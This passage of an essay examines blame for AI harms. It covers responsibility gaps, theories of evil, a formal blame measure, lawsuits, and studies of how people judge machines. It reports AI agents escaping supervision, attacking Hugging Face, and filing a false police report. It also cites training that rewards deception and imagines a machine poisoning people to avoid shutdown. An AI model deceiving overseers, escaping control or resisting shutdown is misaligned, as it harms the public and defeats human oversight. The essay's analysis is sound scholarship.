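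Testing can also make the problem worse. Karnofsky warns in his Cold Takes post that developers may stop only the bad behaviour they detect. Training would then reward whatever they missed, including patience and better deception. He compares the danger to a coup, which is hard to foresee because the plotters hide it. If he is right, a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems this year may catch far fewer once developers train against it.

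### Why malice may still deserve its own test

The example counts every dangerous system as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. The indifferent optimiser would kill people but would have no reason to keep them alive in pain. A machine that valued suffering for its own sake would have a reason to produce as much of it as possible, for as long as possible. Many people think this would be worse than extinction.

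Suppose a malicious system would do 100 times as much harm as an indifferent one. The 50 malicious systems in the regulator's sample then account for about 92% of the expected harm, although they are only a tenth of the dangerous systems. A clean result on the hostility test still barely changes the risk of a disaster, but it reduces the expected harm from a system by about 83% because it removes most of the risk that the system is malicious.

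In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) list several ways an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering even without malice. It might exploit people as a resource, cause suffering as a side effect of another goal, or inflict it to deter resistance. In the last case it would be aiming at suffering, but only as a means. They also warn that an AI might faithfully serve values that neglect suffering, for instance by expanding factory farming, which involves an enormous number of animals even though farmers don't cage hens out of hatred.

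Unlike other sources of harm, malice gives an agent no reason to stop. A machine that tortures people to make them obey gains nothing by continuing once they obey, and a farm that finds a cheaper way to produce eggs may have no further use for the hens. Only a machine that wanted the suffering itself would resist every substitute. How hard to look for such a machine depends on how likely it is and how much worse it would be, and nobody has good estimates of either. But passing a hostility test is so little protection against indifference that a developer who runs one also needs to test for indifference.

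## Who is to blame when an AI does great harm without malice

If a company tests its machine only for hostility and then releases one that kills people through indifference, the company is at fault for relying on the wrong test. It is harder to say who is to blame if the company ran every known test and the machine still killed people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called cases like this a "responsibility gap". We usually blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does, because they control it. But a machine that learns from experience can follow rules that nobody wrote, and Matthias argued that neither its maker nor its operator can then predict what it will do. He thought it would be unjust to blame them for what they could neither predict nor control, so society would have to do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

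In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control it. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths. He compared the robots to child soldiers, who decide for themselves whom to shoot but are too immature to bear full responsibility. His critics can use the same comparison, since an officer who sends children to fight is plainly to blame for sending them, even if he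 could not have known whom they would kill.

In 2016, John Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap. When somebody suffers a serious wrong, people usually want to see the culprit punished, and paying the victims doesn't satisfy that wish. An insurer can compensate a family for a death that was nobody's fault, but there is still nobody to punish. If a robot caused the death, people may feel resentment with no fitting target. Danaher worried that they would then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also noted that people who reject retribution as a reason for punishment might welcome the gap as a chance to abandon it.

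### What the makers need to foresee

Matthias's argument depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be to blame for it. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open cannot predict whether the tiger will attack anyone, or whom, but he is still to blame if it does. Similarly, a developer may know that AI agents of a certain kind break into computers without being able to predict which computer an agent will break into. Unpredictability can even make the developer's fault worse, since it is a reason to keep the agent contained.

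Matthias could reply that a learning machine might do a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. This is possible, but it is a poor excuse for disasters that people have described for years, such as an indifferent machine taking the resources people need. The excuse is also weaker for a great harm than for a small one. A company that has run every known test on a translation program can reasonably release it. But if a machine could kill millions and the known tests are unreliable, releasing it could be reckless even if it passed every one.

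Some philosophers deny that autonomous machines act without anyone in charge. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that self-driving cars and military robots mostly work in partnership with people, who set their goals, supervise them and can change how they behave. On this view, the people resemble managers, who answer for much of what their staff do without choosing every step. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap in responsibility, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. For instance, we can demand an explanation or a change in behaviour without demanding remorse.

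Designers deserve blame for what they did or failed to do, such as releasing a machine against their testers' advice. Yacobi (2025) goes further and concludes that designers are fully accountable for what AI systems do, but this doesn't follow from his claim that the machines cannot be moral agents. One party isn't guilty just because another can't be blamed. A park ranger, for example, isn't automatically to blame when a rattlesnake kills a hiker.

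If everyone involved took as much care as the danger required, there may be nobody to blame. That would leave a gap in responsibility, but it would not be an injustice. Having nobody to blame is frustrating, as it is after an earthquake, and in both cases the right response is to help the victims and prepare better for the next disaster.

### The wrong person and too many people

When an AI does harm, people may blame whoever was nearest. In a chapter on military teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) warns that society is likely to punish the operators after an incident, while those who built and deployed the system escape punishment. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

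Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve each target that a system recommends, and cannot see the evidence behind the recommendation. He approves a strike that kills a family. On Devitt's account, people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, control their own decision and can intervene. The officer can intervene by pressing a button, but he hardly meets the other two conditions. Devitt distinguishes good apples whom the military has "cooked" by putting them in an impossible position from "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to decide. But an operator who could have read the evidence and never bothered is still to blame, because Devitt excuses ignorance only when people have not brought it on themselves.

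Another option is to blame the institution. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that armies often describe civilian deaths as accidents or the work of a few bad soldiers when their own rules and procedures made those deaths likely. Crawford thinks military organisations should count as moral agents. Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. If this objection succeeds, it exempts a company from blame for the same reason it exempts the company's machine. Anyone who blames the company but not the machine therefore needs to identify another difference between them. The best candidate is that a company consists of people who can feel guilty about its rules and change them.

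Responsibility can also be spread so thinly that nobody acts. One remedy is to make someone responsible for dealing with problems before they occur. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which Devitt quotes, distinguishes this role responsibility, the duty to deal with a problem, from moral and legal responsibility. A manager who has accepted the duty to watch for dangerous behaviour cannot later claim that everyone thought somebody else was watching. Assigning responsibility in advance also worked for the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

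### Doing evil and being complicit in it

Someone can be blameworthy without having done evil. In the earlier example, the directors released the indifferent optimiser despite their testers' warnings about it. Suppose that a customer runs the machine, sees it buying up farmland and lets it carry on because his profits are rising. The table applies each account to the directors, the customer and the machine. Except where noted, the machine is assumed to be a responsible agent.

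| Account | The machine | The directors | The customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekes | No evil, because it has no ill will | No evil, because they only wanted to beat a competitor | No evil, because he only wanted the profits |
| Garrard | Evil, because people's lives count for nothing in its plans | Evil only if the danger to people did not move them at all | Evil only if the danger to people did not move him at all |
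| Morton | Evil, if it learned a way of choosing that rules out no killing | Evil, if they had learned to treat mass death as an ordinary business risk | Evil, if he had learned to do the same |
| Arendt | Not thoughtless in her sense, if it cannot think | Evil, if they never stopped to ask what they were doing | Evil, if he never stopped to ask either |
| Card | Its wrong makes the starvation an evil | Their wrong makes the starvation an evil | His wrong makes it an evil too, if he could have foreseen it and stopped it |

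Kekes's theory implies that nobody did evil, though millions of people died and three parties could have prevented it. He can still say that the directors did something terrible and belong in prison, so his theory leaves no gap in responsibility. But it also implies that the worst catastrophe in history might involve no evil, which many people would find hard to accept.

Card's theory has the opposite problem, since it may condemn too many people. Engineers wrote the machine's code, banks lent the company money and shoppers bought the cheap paperclips. Some of them may have been culpably careless about a danger they could have foreseen. Calder argues in *Evil and Feminist Ethics* that Card meant to separate doing evil from complicity in it but can't do so with her theory. He traces the problem to her neglect of relationships and draws on other feminist philosophers, including Nel Noddings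 and Eva Kittay, to correct it. He therefore requires an evildoer to be close to the victim or the harm, and treats anyone more distant as complicit at most.

This gives a sensible verdict on the shoppers, who are too far from the starvation to have done evil. The directors are a harder case. They never meet the victims, so they can be close to the harm only through their own agency. If the machine is just a tool, they are close to the harm, as somebody who fires a missile is close to the explosion. If the machine chooses its own plans, another agent stands between them and the victims, and they may be only complicit. It would be strange if the directors could reduce the charge against themselves by making their machine more independent, since its independence made it dangerous.

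A further difficulty arises if the machine makes plans but isn't a moral agent. An accomplice must be complicit in someone else's evil, and nothing this machine does is evil, so the directors would be neither evildoers nor accomplices. Calder could avoid this result by saying that only a responsible agent can come between people and the harm they cause. Someone who sets a fierce dog on a child has himself attacked the child, even though the dog did the biting. The directors did not aim their machine at anyone, so they are more like an owner who lets the dog loose near a school, but that owner isn't a mere accomplice to the dog's attack either.

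### A measure of blame that leaves out malice

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives a way to measure blame without asking whether anyone wished for the harm. It compares what the agent did, *a*, with something else the agent could have done, *b*:

blame for *a* compared with *b* = δ × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N

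Here δ is how much more likely the harm was with *a* than with *b*, or zero if *a* made it no more likely. The extra cost is how much more *b* would have cost the agent than *a*, for example in effort or danger, or zero if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any option. The larger N is, the less an extra cost reduces the agent's blame.

Blame depends partly on how much someone would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm, since we don't usually blame people for refusing to make enormous sacrifices. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob much, even though his inaction made Tom's death certain.

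Suppose a company releases a machine that has a 0.9 chance of causing a disaster. More safety work would have cut the chance to 0.1, so δ, the reduction in risk, is 0.8. If the work would have cost 2 more and N is 10, the blame is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64. The company could also have cancelled the machine, which would have removed the risk at an extra cost of 6.

| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Blame if N is 10 | Blame if N is 100 |
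|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more safety work | 0.8 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Cancel the machine | 0.9 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

An agent's overall blame is its highest blame score across the alternatives it could have chosen. With N at 10, the company scores 0.64, mainly for skipping safety work it could afford. With N at 100, costs hardly affect the score, so the company scores 0.85 for not cancelling the machine.

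A director who secretly hoped for the disaster would get the same score as one who dreaded it, if their costs were the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner still treat motives as relevant. They define intention separately and think that a judgement of moral responsibility needs both the score and an assessment of intention, along with a finding that the act caused the harm.

Motives can still affect the score through the costs, which depend on the agent's own preferences. A sadist may find it very hard to leave people alone, and the optimiser would count every lost paperclip as a cost. If a judge accepted these costs, both would score lower because they cared about the wrong things. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly let whoever uses the measure decide what counts as a cost. A judge could therefore refuse to count the paperclips, but would need a moral reason that the formula doesn't provide.

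The judge must also decide whose estimate of the risk to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may prescribe a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with heart disease. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say we should then use the probabilities the person ought to have had. A company could not lower its score by declining to test its machine, because a judge would ask what the tests would have shown.

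The measure can assign little blame to each member of a group even when the group causes great harm. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a group of fishermen catch so much that the fish stock collapses. Each expects the others to overfish whatever he does, so his own restraint would have made little difference and his blame is low. Similarly, suppose five AI companies are in a race, and each correctly believes that the chance of disaster is 0.80 if all five compete and 0.78 if it drops out. Ignoring costs, each company's blame is 0.02, for a total of 0.10. But if the five could have removed the danger by agreeing to stop, the group's blame is 0.80 when it is treated as one agent.

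Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this sort of result "disconcerting" and suggest judging the group as a single agent, but they leave open how to divide the blame among its members. In the example, most of the blame belongs to the group but not to any company in it. This gap would remain even if the companies could predict exactly what their systems would do, so it is not caused by the systems' ability to learn.

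### Legal standards that don't depend on intent

Courts already hold people liable for many harms they did not intend. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that judges should treat AI systems the same way. But some laws depend on what a person knew or meant. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, the claim seems to fail when a chatbot falsely calls the politician a criminal.

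Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. A court would ask whether the people who designed and deployed the chatbot took reasonable care to reduce the risk of false accusations. Ayres and Balkin compare AI systems to agents in the legal sense, such as employees, whose employers can be liable for what they do at work. In their view, a company should not owe a lighter duty of care because it replaced a human agent with a machine.

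Ayres and Balkin's proposal would be useful even if some AI systems have intentions. By Ward and colleagues' test, a machine that poisons people to prevent a shutdown intends their deaths, but the victims' families could win compensation without first proving anything about the machine's mind. An objective standard is less suitable for deciding who did evil, since by design it leaves out much of what matters in motive-based accounts.

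California's lawsuit against OpenAI bases blame on foreseeability. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed protections from them during experiments, and tested them in a poorly supervised environment with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

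This directly denies Matthias's gap. The state alleges that OpenAI could have predicted that dangerous agents in a badly secured environment would get out and attack someone, though not that it could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Bonta made the moral point more bluntly at a press conference, where he refused to "pass off the blame to machines" and held the people who build and run them responsible (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*).

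California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The company was reckless if employees saw the signs, understood the danger and carried on, and negligent if they should have noticed the signs but did not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to more than 80 when speaking to investigators. That would matter more to the separate charge that OpenAI misled people about safety.

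Bonta calls some of what the models did "malicious," including their attacks on other companies. In computer security, the word often means only that someone broke in or ran harmful code. The state's case against OpenAI doesn't depend on the agents having been malicious in the ordinary sense. The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices and another against public nuisances, which include interference with rights a community shares.

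*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI also says that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak excuse, because if every major developer knew of the problem, OpenAI did too, which makes the attack easier to foresee. The stronger safeguards count in OpenAI's favour now, but they may suggest it could have taken more care before July.

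The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 for every proven violation. In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested the allegations. Even if they are all true, the attack would not be an evil under Card's theory, because the harm was not intolerable. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is a serious intrusion but falls short of that standard.

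Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving several companies' agents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. Suing the competitors together avoids part of the fishermen's problem, because no company can point out that the others would have carried on without it. A court order against all five could change what they do as a group, whereas an order against one might just help its rivals. But the court would still have to find that each company had broken the law.

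In other cases, a human user supplied the malice. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a suit that refers to alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The state's claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. Strict liability doesn't require fault, so a court applying it could make the company pay without deciding whether it deserved any blame. Calder would presumably ask whether OpenAI was even complicit, which would depend on what its chatbot contributed and what the company should have done to prevent it.

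### How people judge machines

Juries and voters may not draw these distinctions, so how people judge machines in practice matters too. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues presented dozens of scenarios to Americans. Some participants read that a person was responsible, and others read the same story about a machine. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and the politician or algorithm in charge can either save half the people for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone. The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, whose good intentions seemed to count in his favour. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

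If this is right, most people already judge machines roughly as a harm-based account would, at least in not looking for a motive. But Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart found in two experiments published in 2021 that people do look for a guilty mind in machines. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The researchers varied the system's sophistication. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more likely to think so if it was more sophisticated. They also seemed to shift blame from the person using a sophisticated system to the system itself.

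In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, 513 people read about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly took a serious risk. They blamed all three to a similar extent and attributed similar mental states to them. Stuart and Kneer let participants say that the robot "knew" of the danger only metaphorically, but most did not. Philosophers who think it absurd to blame a robot will have to explain why so many people do.

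Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less when the risk led to harm than when nothing bad happened. This is hard to reconcile with Hidalgo's finding that people judge machines by outcomes, which would predict more blame after harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people become wary of excusing the humans. That is plausible, but the two teams used different stories and questions, and either difference could explain the conflict. The public may not have one fixed way of judging machines.

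People may also overestimate how moral a machine is. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations, one by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4, of why an action was or wasn't wrong. Before they learned that a computer was involved, the adults rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. A user who followed harmful advice from such a persuasive system would be less to blame than one who followed obviously bad advice, and the system's makers would be more to blame if they knew how readily people trusted it.

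In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people infer good morals from intelligence alone, using nine studies with about 3,900 people. In one, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Participants told that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI extremely intelligent expected better morals than those told that the intelligence was very low. In another study, with 739 people, a breakthrough suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. Moral ratings then rose 0.89 points more for the AI than for the man on a seven-point scale.

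In a study of 353 people, Myers and Everett described only how good an agent was at achieving its goals, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. People still expected the more capable agent to understand morality better and to be more motivated by it, so the inference did not depend on a broader idea of intelligence that might include wisdom. By this reasoning, the indifferent optimiser would seem more decent as it got better at making paperclips. Myers and Everett note that more capable models now tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety work. People could therefore be badly wrong about a model whose developers had skipped that work, even if they are right about today's models.

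In some of Myers and Everett's pilot studies, people expected a cleverer machine to be both more moral and more dangerous. Myers and Everett did not ask whom people would blame if it hurt someone, but Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment suggests that people would shift some blame from the human user to the machine. They might also shift some away from its makers. If so, a company could attract less blame by advertising how clever its machine is, even though a more capable machine gives the company more reason to be careful.
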